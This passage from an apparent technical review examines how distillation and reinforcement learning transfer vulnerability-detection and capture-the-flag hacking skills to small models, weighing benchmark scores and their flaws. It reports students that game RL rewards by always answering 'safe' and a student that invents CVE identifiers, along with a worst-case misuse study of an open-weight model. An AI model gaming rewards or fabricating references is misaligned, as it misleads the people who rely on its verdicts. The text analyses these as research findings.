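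### Explanations written with the answer known

The biggest reason to doubt that these results apply to distillation in general is that GPT-5.4 already had the answer when it wrote the explanations. For the function at the start of this section, a commit message such as "reject names longer than 64 bytes" would point the teacher straight to the missing check, while the student has to find it from the code alone.

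Li and colleagues tested how much this matters, with DeepSeek-R1-0528 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student. Their training set had 15,594 functions, along with related definitions and the functions they call. For one version of the training data, they gave the teacher the CWE, a description of the flaw, the commit message and the patch itself. For the other, they gave it only the code and generated eight attempts at each function. A judge model then kept the attempts that matched the real cause of the flaw or, for patched code, correctly found that flaw absent.

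They scored the students on new pairs, counting a pair as correct only if the student identified the real cause in the vulnerable half and didn't report it in the patched half. The student trained on the teacher's unaided attempts got about three times as many pairs right as the other student, which made up CVE identifiers (catalogue numbers for known vulnerabilities) and described types of flaw that weren't in the code. That student had learned to write as if it had seen background information that was never in its prompt.

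The paper gives this comparison only as a ratio. If the better student is the one that scores 14.95% elsewhere in the paper, the other got about 5% of pairs right, which would be worse than Qwen3-4B's 7.45% before any training. Training only on the teacher's final answers improved the weaker result by 37%, which would bring it to about 7%. The known-answer explanations would therefore have lowered the student's score.

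This is strong evidence that how the teacher writes its reasoning can decide whether distillation works, but the two training sets also differed in difficulty, and probably in size, because discarding failed attempts leaves out the functions that the teacher couldn't solve. The teacher with the answer also saw the patch, which GPT-5.4 apparently didn't. Huang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B ended up slightly better than it started, so their explanations were probably less harmful. Even so, their study mainly tests whether students can learn from justifications, and provides much less evidence about what they could learn from a frontier model's own search for a flaw.

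The 138 correct verdicts from Qwen3-4B also suggest how much faulty reasoning might pass a filter that checks only the teacher's verdict. Nie and colleagues used such a filter for VulnLLM-R, though a stronger teacher should reach correct verdicts through faulty reasoning less often.

### Wrong labels and missing callers

Many of the functions labelled vulnerable probably aren't. Researchers usually build these datasets from commits that fix a security flaw and assume that every function the commit changed was vulnerable, but commits often tidy up other code too. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* reports manual checks in which 60% of "vulnerable" labels were correct in DiverseVul, 51.7% in CVEfixes and 86% to 92% in PrimeVul, depending on the labelling method. Huang and colleagues used PrimeVul's labels when labels conflicted, but most of their vulnerable functions must come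 from the less accurate collections, since PrimeVul contains only 6,968 vulnerable functions.

Wrong labels do particular damage when the teacher has to justify them. GPT-5.4's instructions presented each label as fact, so it had no way to object. The training set has about 22,000 functions labelled vulnerable. If 60% of those labels are right, GPT-5.4 explained roughly 9,000 flaws that don't exist. A student trained on these explanations would learn to argue convincingly for a flaw whether or not the code contains one.

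Wrong labels also lower the best possible score. With 60% of the labels right, a perfect detector would flag only 60% of the functions labelled vulnerable and none of the patched ones, for a discrimination of 60 points. Wrong labels alone can't explain the students' results. If Qwen3-8B flagged the mislabelled functions about as often as the patched ones, its true discrimination would be around 11 points instead of 6.4, which is still very low.

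A single function often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. For example, the unpatched version of `set_name` is safe in practice if every caller already rejects names over 64 bytes. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) studied the most popular datasets and found that in almost all cases nobody could decide whether a function was vulnerable without knowing how other code calls it. It also found that a model could score highly using only counts of the words in each function, which would explain how students can do so well against unrelated code while learning little about flaws.

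Missing context may matter less for pairs than this suggests. A new length check strongly suggests that the old version needed one, and a model could learn to treat unchecked copies as vulnerable unless there is evidence otherwise. But nobody measured how well human experts do on these pairs, so the highest score a model could realistically reach is unknown. The extra code that Li and colleagues supplied provides only some of the missing context, since it includes the functions that the target calls but not the ones that call it.

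The students were small and lightly fine-tuned, which also limits the conclusions. Huang and colleagues argue that larger models would probably have the same problem unless they were trained differently, but they did not test any. In mathematics, larger students gained much more from long traces than small ones did, and the same could be true for security tasks.

### How much of the teacher's lead the students gained

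Huang and colleagues report no test of GPT-5.4 on the pairs, so nobody can tell whether distillation closed most of the gap between student and teacher or almost none of it. The teacher could have been poor at the task too. GPT-5.2, an earlier model in the same family, got only 8% of PrimeVul pairs right when Cichoń and Dmitruk tested it, with a discrimination of 7 points. Qwen3-8B's rise from 3.4 to 6.4 closed over 80% of the gap if GPT-5.4 would have scored 7 points on Huang and colleagues' pairs, but only about 6% if it would have scored 50.

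Cichoń and Dmitruk's data allow a rough estimate of how much students gain from general reasoning traces. On 1,000 pairs, DeepSeek-R1 had a discrimination of 12.7 points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output scored 1.9, and the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.3. Training on R1's output therefore appears to have closed about 13% of the gap between the ordinary Llama and R1, but both Llama scores are so close to zero that the true figure could be zero. In contest mathematics, by contrast, DeepSeek's students closed most of the gap.

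The best direct measurement comes from Li and colleagues, who ran their teacher on the same test as their student. DeepSeek-R1-0528 got 21.55% of pairs right, while Qwen3-4B went from 7.45% to 14.95% after fine-tuning on the filtered attempts. That closed 53% of the gap, or 68% after subtracting reversed pairs. Unlike Qwen3-8B's rise in F1, then, most of this improvement was real discrimination. But the teacher failed on nearly four pairs in five, so even a student that matched it would have got most pairs wrong.

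## Small students that beat their teachers at finding vulnerabilities

Most distilled students described so far performed much worse than their teachers. VulnLLM-R, the 7-billion-parameter detector that Nie and colleagues built in 2025, is an apparent exception. In their tests, it outscored both of its teachers and two commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### How a student can overtake its teacher

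A student can overtake its teacher because it doesn't have to imitate everything the teacher writes. Suppose a teacher finds the flaw in a function in 30% of its attempts. In eight attempts, it has a 94% chance of being right at least once. Rejection sampling keeps only the correct attempts, so the student is trained on correct answers for a function that the teacher usually gets wrong. The extra information comes from the label used to select those attempts, which the teacher didn't have.

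Repeated attempts don't help with a flaw that the teacher never detects. A second teacher that misses different flaws might detect it, and people can write down information that neither teacher has.

A narrow task also reduces the disadvantage of being small. A general model like o3 must be able to write essays and solve equations, while VulnLLM-R only has to judge code and name one of a few dozen types of flaw. VulnLLM-R was also trained on code much like the test code. This advantage doesn't come from the teacher, since a student trained only on labels has it too. The label-only student's score is therefore as important as the teacher's for judging what distillation achieved.

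### Building VulnLLM-R

The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Nie and colleagues assembled about 13,000 labelled samples in Python, C and C++. The main sources for C and C++ were PrimeVul, the synthetic test suite Juliet, and ARVO, a collection of real bugs that each come with an input that crashes the program. To clean the PrimeVul samples, the team asked o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 twice each whether the code contained enough context to reach a verdict. If any of the six answers was no, a person checked the sample, and the team dropped it if the person agreed that the context was insufficient.

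The two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, initially answered only a small fraction of the samples correctly. The researchers therefore had each teacher try every sample eight times and kept the correct answer with the shortest reasoning. They discarded samples where the prompt and reasoning together exceeded 32,000 tokens.

When all the attempts at a sample failed, the researchers studied typical mistakes and wrote general advice for the teachers, producing 73 guides that covered 19 CWEs. One concerns path traversal (CWE-22), where an attacker uses a file name such as `../../secret` to escape from a permitted folder. Its advice is to check that the program first works out the file's real location. Asking the teachers again with the guides yielded about 30% more training data. The guides did not appear in the student's prompts, so the student had to learn to follow the advice without seeing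 it.

A guide is a much weaker hint than the commit messages GPT-5.4 saw in the study by Huang and colleagues, because it describes what to look for in general, not where the flaw is. Some guides may still encourage shortcuts. The one for stack overflows (CWE-121) includes the instruction to "recognize the addition of a condition of data size as a fix". A student that learned to apply this too literally would judge a version of `set_name` safe even if its length check allowed 4,096 bytes.

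The filter is also stricter for vulnerable code than for safe code. An answer about a vulnerable function has to include the right CWE, but an answer about a safe function only has to be "not vulnerable". If both teachers gave that answer one time in five regardless of the code, at least one of 16 attempts at a safe function would pass the filter 97% of the time. Keeping the shortest reasoning might even favour these guesses.

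Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the student twice, first on the full traces and then on summaries that DeepSeek-R1 wrote of them. The finished model wrote an average of 362 tokens per function. To get a verdict, they queried it four times, collected two to five candidate CWEs from its answers, and then asked it whether the code had one of those flaws.

### Scores and ablations

In Nie and colleagues' charts, VulnLLM-R had a higher F1 than the original Qwen model, both teachers, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every language they tested.

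They also trained versions of the student with parts of the recipe missing. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, where "unseen" CWEs are types of flaw that were absent from the training data:

| Training | Python, all | Python, unseen CWEs | C, all | C, unseen CWEs | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 72.3 | 71.9 | 73.7 | 77.6 | 87.0 |
| Labels only, no reasoning | 79.7 | 49.7 | 78.4 | 68.3 | 72.7 |
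| Raw traces from both teachers | 67.5 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 35.9 | 69.0 |

The student trained only on labels beat the one trained with the full recipe on the complete Python and C sets. If these are the same sets as in the main comparison, it also beat o3, Claude and both teachers without ever having seen a teacher's reasoning. Most of VulnLLM-R's lead in Python and C could therefore come from training on labelled code of the same kind as the test code. Huang and colleagues likewise found that labels worked better than explanations when the training and test data were of the same kind.

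Reasoning helped with unfamiliar code. On unseen Python CWEs, the label-only student scored 30 points lower than on the whole Python set, while VulnLLM-R's score hardly changed. VulnLLM-R also scored 14 points higher than the label-only student in Java, a language neither had trained on. This is the study's best evidence that the student learned something from traces that it didn't learn from labels. The Python result is uncertain, though, because the test set has only 142 Python functions, of which probably a few dozen have unseen CWEs.

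The raw traces were much less useful. Given the mix of vulnerable and safe functions in the test data, a program that flagged every function, without having to name the CWE, would have an F1 of about 67% in Python, 57% in C and 69% in Java. The student trained on raw traces did have to name the CWE, so it must have had some ability to identify the type of flaw, but it scored almost exactly the same as this crude detector.

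Adding filtering and guides improved on raw traces across the datasets, and adding summaries improved the results further. The researchers never tested filtering and guides separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Raw traces from both teachers also worked better than raw traces from one. DeepSeek-R1 was better at working out the state of a program, and the two teachers tended to make different kinds of error, which may have balanced out in the student.

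A better base model helped too. In a separate comparison, replacing the student with Qwen3-8B raised F1 from 73.0% to 79.8% in Python and from 60.1% to 64.9% in C and C++. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student reached 68.3% in C and C++. Java scores barely changed with either model.

### Attempts that failed

Several things Nie and colleagues tried without success say more about what transfers than the final scores do.

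The researchers added general reasoning traces from Sky-T1, a dataset of mathematics, science and programming problems, to see whether practice in reasoning would carry over to security. It didn't help, even when they used only the programming problems. They suspect that Qwen had already seen plenty of similar material. The result fits the earlier prediction that finding vulnerabilities depends on specific knowledge as well as working methodically. However, Qwen might have gained more from a larger or better set of general traces.

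They also tried using only patched functions as safe examples, but many patches in these datasets add just one line, and the student learned shortcuts based on such small differences. Some patched functions were also unsafe. For example, PrimeVul contains a "fixed" function from an image library whose patch repaired one flaw but introduced another, later catalogued as CVE-2016-10166. The researchers therefore added ordinary functions, such as simple utilities, to the safe examples. Training on the original PrimeVul data also produced poor models, which they blame on wrong labels and missing context.

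Shortening the traces was difficult. The teachers' reasoning stayed long even when they were instructed to be brief, and cutting it off at a fixed length broke its logic and made the student much worse. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, here the shorter of two correct ones. The resulting model had an F1 of 60.7% in Java, compared with 87.0% for the version trained on summaries.

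RL after distillation made the student miss far more vulnerabilities, because it increasingly answered that code was safe. The rewards probably explain this. The model got the highest reward for a correct verdict with the right CWE, less for correctly saying "vulnerable" but naming the wrong CWE, and less again for a wrong verdict. Suppose these rewards were 1, 0.5 and 0. Let $p$ be the probability that a function is vulnerable and $q$ the probability that the model would name the right CWE if it is. Answering "vulnerable" earns $p(0.5+0.5q)$ on average and answering "safe" earns $1-p$, so flagging the function pays only if

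$$p > \frac{1}{1.5+0.5q}$$

If the model names the right CWE 40% of the time, it should flag a function only when it is at least 59% confident that the function is vulnerable. A model that can't distinguish vulnerable code from safe code does best by always answering "safe" when the two are equally common.

The researchers made matters worse by using RL only on samples that the teachers had failed to solve. Their RL method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same function and learns from the differences in reward, so it learns nothing when every attempt fails equally badly. The failure is therefore weak evidence against RL in security generally. Li and colleagues also found that rewarding the verdict alone encouraged this kind of cheating, and they got much better results when a judge model checked whether the student had found the real cause. They add that too much fine-tuning beforehand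 can make a student's attempts too similar for RL to work well.

### Old rivals and familiar test code

Both commercial models came out in early 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them. It is also uncertain which OpenAI model VulnLLM-R beat. The paper names o3, but VulnLLM-R's download page, UCSB-SURFI's *VulnLLM-R-7B*, names o3-mini, a smaller model. Both the paper and the page describe VulnLLM-R as about 30 times smaller than the commercial models, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its model's size.

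DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are also fairly weak at this task, so the student didn't have to do very well to beat them. The result shows that a student can overtake open teachers that often fail, but it may not extend to a frontier model that usually succeeds, because that model's outputs would contain fewer errors for filtering to remove.

The test code resembled the training code more than the labels "unseen" and "Java" suggest. For each CWE in Juliet, Nie and colleagues put up to 10 C and C++ files in the test set and up to 100 in the training set. They removed any samples that shared 20 consecutive tokens, but files written to the same pattern can differ enough in wording to pass that filter. The Java tests, which make up three quarters of the test samples, all came from Juliet too. VulnLLM-R's 87% in Java therefore shows that it can apply what it learned from one part of a synthetic suite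 to another, which is less impressive than finding flaws in real Java programs.

The researchers also tested VulnLLM-R on five whole projects with known flaws, taken from a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They first trained it further on sessions in which o3 used code-search tools, so this version did have a proprietary teacher. It produced fewer false alarms than o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same system and found about as many flaws on most projects. In the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, which had two known flaws, Claude flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057.

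VulnLLM-R fell behind the commercial models on the web server Nginx, where it missed some flaws that depended on functions far apart in the code. O3 and Claude sometimes found these flaws without seeing the relevant functions, apparently because their broader knowledge included how Nginx handles requests. The commercial models may also have been lucky. The scoring counted a flaw as found if a model flagged any function that the official patch changed, so a model that flags half of a project will find many flaws by accident.

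### Other specialist models

Weyssow, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R2Vul*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder students of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on reasoning from the 32-billion-parameter version. As in *VulReaD*, the teacher argued for both the true label and the opposite one, here for more than 18,000 functions in five languages. The students learned to prefer the argument for the true label through a method called ORPO, which adds a second term to ordinary fine-tuning:

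$$\log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the valid argument, $y^-$ is the flawed one, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and the odds of an argument are its probability divided by one minus that probability. Training maximises this term, which makes the valid argument more likely and the flawed one less likely. SFT gives the student no flawed arguments to avoid.

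Weyssow and colleagues report that their students beat versions trained with SFT or on labels alone, and that the 1.5-billion-parameter student rivalled larger models. They acknowledge that the teacher would struggle to write such analyses without knowing the answer, so its unaided performance was easy to beat, and the students may have gained more from the labels than from the teacher. The students also detected up to 95% of the vulnerabilities in a separate, manually labelled test, but that figure means little without the false positive rate. Li and colleagues later found that RL on the student's own attempts did better than ORPO.

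A more recent claim comes from Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*. They work for SuperIntel, the company that built the winning model, and tested it on 150 functions from VulnLLM-R's test data. These results follow from their published counts, and the last column is F1 as they report it:

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Discrimination | F1 for vulnerable code | Reported F1 |
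|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 84.6% | 9.7% | 74.9 | 87.4 | 87.3 |
| Codex 5.3 | 82.1% | 15.3% | 66.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | 27.8% | 62.0 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 36.1% | 54.9 | 81.1 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 43.1% | 49.3 | 79.6 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 45.8% | 43.9 | 77.3 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 74.4% | 33.3% | 41.0 | 72.5 | 70.5 |

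The reported F1 seems to be an average of the scores for vulnerable and safe code, which penalises false alarms more heavily than the usual F1 does. On the usual measure, SuperIntel's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrinks from 10 points to 6. SuperIntel misclassified 19 of the 150 functions and Codex 5.3 misclassified 25, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 came last, but it ran without reasoning. Dahiya and colleagues also tried to test Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos, but safeguards blocked their requests.

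SuperIntel's model is much larger than VulnLLM-R. The company started from an unnamed open model with 80 billion parameters and trained it on synthetic examples, many built around known vulnerabilities. The examples walk through an attack or explain how to find and repair the cause. The company used language models and automatic checks to review the examples, then trained for three passes over all of the data and two more over the examples those models rated most effective.

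Dahiya and colleagues don't name the model that wrote the examples, so the student can't be compared with its teacher. They also don't report the 80-billion-parameter model's score before training, or any check for overlap between its training data and the test. The study is some evidence that a specialist can compete with frontier models from early 2026 on this type of test, but almost none about how much distillation contributed. Their model is also tuned to answer "safe" when in doubt, and a frontier model given the same instruction might have raised fewer false alarms.

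Specialised detectors don't always beat general models. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compares VulnLens, a trained detector, with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 526 functions. VulnLens had an F1 of 65.8% and a false positive rate of 32.0%. Only VulnLens was right on 16 functions, but it was wrong on 69 that at least two of the general models got right.

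### VulnLLM-R on vulnerable-patched pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk included VulnLLM-R-7B in their paired test, so it can be compared with Huang and colleagues' students on similar ground. It got about 7% of 1,000 pairs right. That rose to 12% when a judge model read its verdicts, because 27% of its answers used the format from its training instead of the required one. The seven security-tuned models in the test had discrimination scores between −3 and 4 points. DeepSeek-R1, one of VulnLLM-R's teachers, scored about 13 points, and the general-purpose Qwen3-8B scored about 10. On real pairs, VulnLLM-R appears to be well behind a teacher that it beat on its developers' test.

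Unfamiliar code is unlikely to explain this. Of the 1,000 pairs, 423 came from PrimeVul and 367 from ARVO, both of which supplied training data for VulnLLM-R, so the model may have seen some of these functions before. But it worked under worse conditions than its developers intended, with a different prompt, no related functions for context and no shortlist of CWEs. Cichoń and Dmitruk also didn't remove functions that are impossible to judge in isolation.

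Frontier models show a similar contrast. They scored between 41 and 67 points of discrimination on the 150 functions that Dahiya and colleagues used, but on the 1,000 pairs Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 16 and GPT-5.2 about 9. The model versions and prompts differ, but newer models can hardly explain the gap, since Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.7 that scored 55 on the 150 functions. Most of the disagreement between the optimistic and pessimistic studies therefore probably comes from their tests. VulnLLM-R's test data also contains many repaired versions of vulnerable code, but it is cleaner, and much of it is synthetic, with flaws and fixes that follow a pattern.

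Differences in training could explain some of the rest. The best-supported possible explanation is that VulnLLM-R's teachers had to find the answer themselves, while GPT-5.4 already had it. This difference mattered a great deal when Li and colleagues compared the two approaches directly.

Cleaner labels and a mixture of safe examples probably helped too, since VulnLLM-R reports poor results without them. It gives no scores for those failed attempts, though, and the attempt with the original PrimeVul data had both wrong labels and missing context. Nobody has tested the human-written guides separately from filtering. The students trained on GPT-5.4's explanations also haven't been run on VulnLLM-R's test, where they might score much higher than they do on pairs.

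Of the small students, the one from Li and colleagues came closest to its teacher on real pairs. Fine-tuning on filtered attempts closed about half of the gap. RL with rewards for finding the real cause then raised the student's score to 21.1% of pairs, according to Cichoń and Dmitruk, compared with its teacher's 21.55%. In total, training closed about 97% of the gap, but nearly half of the improvement came after distillation, when the student was learning from its own attempts.

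## Multi-step security work learned from recorded sessions

In multi-step security work, the model acts as an agent that runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, often dozens of times. Labelling a function, by contrast, requires only one verdict on code that someone has already selected. To distil multi-step work, developers record a teacher model's sessions, including its reasoning, its commands and the computer's replies, and fine-tune the student model to produce the reasoning and commands.

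### How mistakes compound

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never repairs a mistake, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, it completes 20 steps about 36% of the time and 40 steps about 13% of the time. So 95% accuracy would be excellent for a detector but too low for an agent to complete most long tasks.

Agents can recover, however. If the model notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, its chance of finishing is

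$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of completing a 20-step task without error. Recovery from mistakes matters because repairing half of them raises the chance of success to 60%, and repairing 80% raises it to 82%. These figures are only a guide, since real steps are neither independent nor equally important.

Recovery is also what a teacher's sessions may fail to teach. A session contains only the situations that the teacher's own choices led to. If a weaker student misreads an error message that the teacher would have understood, it ends up somewhere the training data never went. Suppose the student makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still on the teacher's path, and in the worst case gets everything wrong after leaving it. A first mistake at step $t$ of $T$ then spoils up to $T-t+1$ steps,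 so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $T = 20$, the limit is 10.5 wrong steps, compared with 1 for a student that always recovers immediately. Keeping only successful sessions can make the problem worse by discarding sessions where the teacher got badly lost. RL avoids the problem because a student that practises has to deal with its own mistakes.

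### Open teachers

The first controlled studies used capture-the-flag contests, practice competitions in which contestants prove success by submitting a hidden string called the flag. Contest servers usually disappear afterwards, so *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 6,188 solutions that contestants had published. One copy of the open model DeepSeek-V3-0324 played the contestant. A second copy, which could see the solution, made up the computer's replies and gave small hints when the first got stuck. The study kept 9,464 sessions that ended with the right flag.

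In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues ran 658 real challenges instead of simulating them. Two open teacher models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, produced 486 usable sessions, most of them 5 to 15 turns long. The team avoided OpenAI and Anthropic models because of restrictions on distilling them.

Both studies fine-tuned Qwen3 models and tested them on the same 323 challenges, taken from school, university and professional contests. These are the shares solved, in per cent:

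| Model | Before training | After 9,464 simulated sessions | After 486 real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 29.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (teacher) | 30.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder (second teacher for real sessions) | 24.5 | – | – |

Qwen3-32B outperformed its teachers in both studies. It solved 108 challenges after training on the simulated sessions, ten more than DeepSeek-V3-0324. As with VulnLLM-R, the extra information probably came from outside the teacher, here partly from the published solutions. In CTF-Dojo, showing Qwen3-Coder a solution when one was available raised the share of training challenges it solved from 23.9% to 32.5%. The researchers then deleted the solutions from the recorded sessions.

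Explanations that a teacher wrote already knowing the answer did little for students that label functions, and sometimes harmed them. Hints may be safer in multi-step work because a CTF-Dojo teacher given hints still had to run commands that worked. That can't be the whole explanation, because students also learned from Cyber-Zero's simulated replies.

The training seems to have expanded the range of challenges the model can solve, beyond making its occasional successes more reliable. On the university contests, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B solved 7.7% of challenges in one attempt and 9.6% within two, compared with 2.0% and 3.0% for the original. It stayed ahead through five attempts. Lucky guesses can't explain the difference, because guessing a flag is practically impossible. Five attempts may still be too few to show everything the original model could solve.

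Zhuo and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. Qwen3-14B scored 60.4% on the school contests before training, 58.2% after training on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, and 73.6% after training on all of them. Recording three sessions per challenge instead of one raised its university score from 5.7% to 9.9%. The extra sessions may have helped by showing different mistakes and repairs on the same challenge, but they also tripled the amount of training text.

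Some of the gain comes from learning to operate the tools. A 7-billion-parameter agent that other researchers had trained for software engineering initially solved none of the challenges because it failed to follow basic instructions in the new setting. After training on the simulated sessions, it solved 16.7% of them.

Later work moved from contests to real software. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets the code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it in the old version but not in the patched one. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on successful sessions from the open model GLM 5.2. Qwen's CyberGym score rose from 29.6% to 58.1%, well above GLM's 43.3%.

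The teacher had followed a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities, which helped it score 46.5% in 15 minutes per attempt instead of 43.3% in an hour. The student never saw the procedure but learned to follow it. It carried out the procedure's exploration stage 1.3 times per session, while the original Qwen 3.5 almost never did. Yang and colleagues didn't train a student on sessions recorded without the procedure, so we can't tell how much GLM 5.2 contributed and how much the procedure's writers did.

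The size of the gain is also uncertain. The training tasks came partly from ARVO and OSS-Fuzz, two sources of bugs in open-source projects, and CyberGym's tasks also use bugs from OSS-Fuzz. The paper describes no check for overlap between the training and test tasks, and it doesn't give the number of sessions.

### A proprietary teacher

In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison between a proprietary teacher and an open one. They planted 1,034 flaws in 80 real C and C++ projects. They kept a flaw only if the project's own tests still passed and a test input triggered it in the altered version but not in the original. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini produced 1,194 successful sessions on these projects, and the open model Gemma 4 31B produced 880.

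The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Gemma 4 on each set. The largest student was therefore the same model as the open teacher, so one of the six runs trained it on its own successes. They tested the students on SEC-bench, which here meant repairing 150 real C and C++ flaws, and on PatchEval, which has 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python. These are the shares repaired, in per cent:

| Student | SEC-bench: before | Gemma's sessions | GPT's sessions | PatchEval: before | Gemma's sessions | GPT's sessions |
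|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (smallest) | 6.0 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 12.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (teacher) | 74.0 | – | – | 13.0 | – | – |

Training on GPT-5.4-mini's sessions closed 92% of the gap on SEC-bench for the largest student, 12% for the 12B student and 5% for the smallest. Student size therefore mattered far more than the choice of teacher. The largest student gained 6.7 points from training on its own sessions, almost half of the 14.7 points it gained from GPT-5.4-mini's. Without that comparison, researchers would have credited the whole improvement to the stronger teacher.

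The remaining 8 points are suggestive rather than conclusive. Together, the two 31B students solved 82% of the tasks, which implies that the one taught by GPT-5.4-mini solved 26 tasks that the other missed, and missed 14 that the other solved. If the two students were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini also supplied a third more sessions, and the number of sessions affects scores. Doubling Gemma's sessions from 440 to 880 raised the 12B student's score from 12.1% to 16.0%. With 220 sessions, it scored 3.6%, below its score before training.

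GPT-5.4-mini's advantage as a teacher was more consistent on PatchEval, where its students led at every size even though the training data contained none of the benchmark's three languages. The 12B student repaired almost as many flaws as GPT-5.4-mini, which repaired only 13%.

Lbath and colleagues also examined how the students improved. They split each SEC-bench score into two parts:

$$\text{score} = c\,q_v + (1-c)\,q_u$$

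Here $c$ is the share of tasks on which the agent edited the code and then tested the edit, $q_v$ is its success rate on those tasks, and $q_u$ is its success rate on the rest. Before training, the 12B student typically made repeated edits without testing any of them. Training raised $c$ from 21% to 83% but left $q_v$ flat, so the student learned to test its edits but did not get better at repairing code. The 31B student already tested its edits on 93% of tasks before training. Its $q_v$ rose by 10 points, which looks more like a gain in skill.

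Habits transferred more easily than ability. The teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, edits and tests in a single command in 51% of its turns. The 12B student did this in 7% of its turns before fine-tuning and 55% after, but it solved only 16.7% of the tasks, compared with the teacher's 74.0%. The 31B student did it in only 22% of its turns after fine-tuning, yet came within two tasks of the teacher's score.

After training on GPT-5.4-mini's sessions, the smallest student solved 14 tasks, all of which its teacher could also solve, but none of the nine it had solved before. The 31B student still solved 79 of its original 87 tasks, plus ten that neither it nor its teacher had solved. This difference is consistent with the coverage problem, since a weak student departs from the teacher's steps more often, but a small model could also lack the capacity for the new skill.

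### Practice instead of imitation

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous the company's open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone deliberately trained it for harm. They used reinforcement learning to train the 120-billion-parameter version on 264 security contest challenges, with access to a terminal and a web browser. Its score on professional contests rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below that of OpenAI's o3. On simulated networks that required a long chain of steps, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints.

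The same researchers also tried imitation, fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful sessions from an internal precursor of o3, but saw no improvement. They then had gpt-oss reword the sessions before training, to bring the writing closer to its own style, but this didn't help either. Unfamiliar style therefore seems unlikely to explain the failure, although it greatly hurt student models in mathematics and science.

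Wallace and colleagues found that most failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Gpt-oss had already had extensive training as a general agent, so it lacked the easy gain the 12B Gemma student got from learning to test its edits. But the set of 264 challenges was small and contained no real, previously unknown flaws. The study is stronger evidence that a little specialised training adds little to such a model than that either method can only produce small gains.

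Practice on a larger scale has apparently achieved much more since then. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came close to American models at security work in August 2026. Z.ai didn't train the model as a security specialist and attributes its ability to more RL in longer and more varied software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. This fits OpenAI's finding that limited general agent skill held gpt-oss back, but it is the developer's own explanation and no controlled comparison supports it.

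Open models still trailed proprietary ones on some tests. In July 2026, American and British government institutes tested another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best proprietary models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

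Researchers now often fine-tune a student on a teacher's outputs before training it with RL, as OpenAI did with its summary-trained and trace-trained students. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) applies this approach to one kind of Linux security task, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the student. Fine-tuning on 2,000 sessions with long reasoning, recorded without guidance for the teacher, gave the best starting point for RL, with a 73.2% success rate over 500 held-out runs. Sessions with short or no reasoning gave worse results, as did sessions from a guided teacher.

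### Open models named after Mythos

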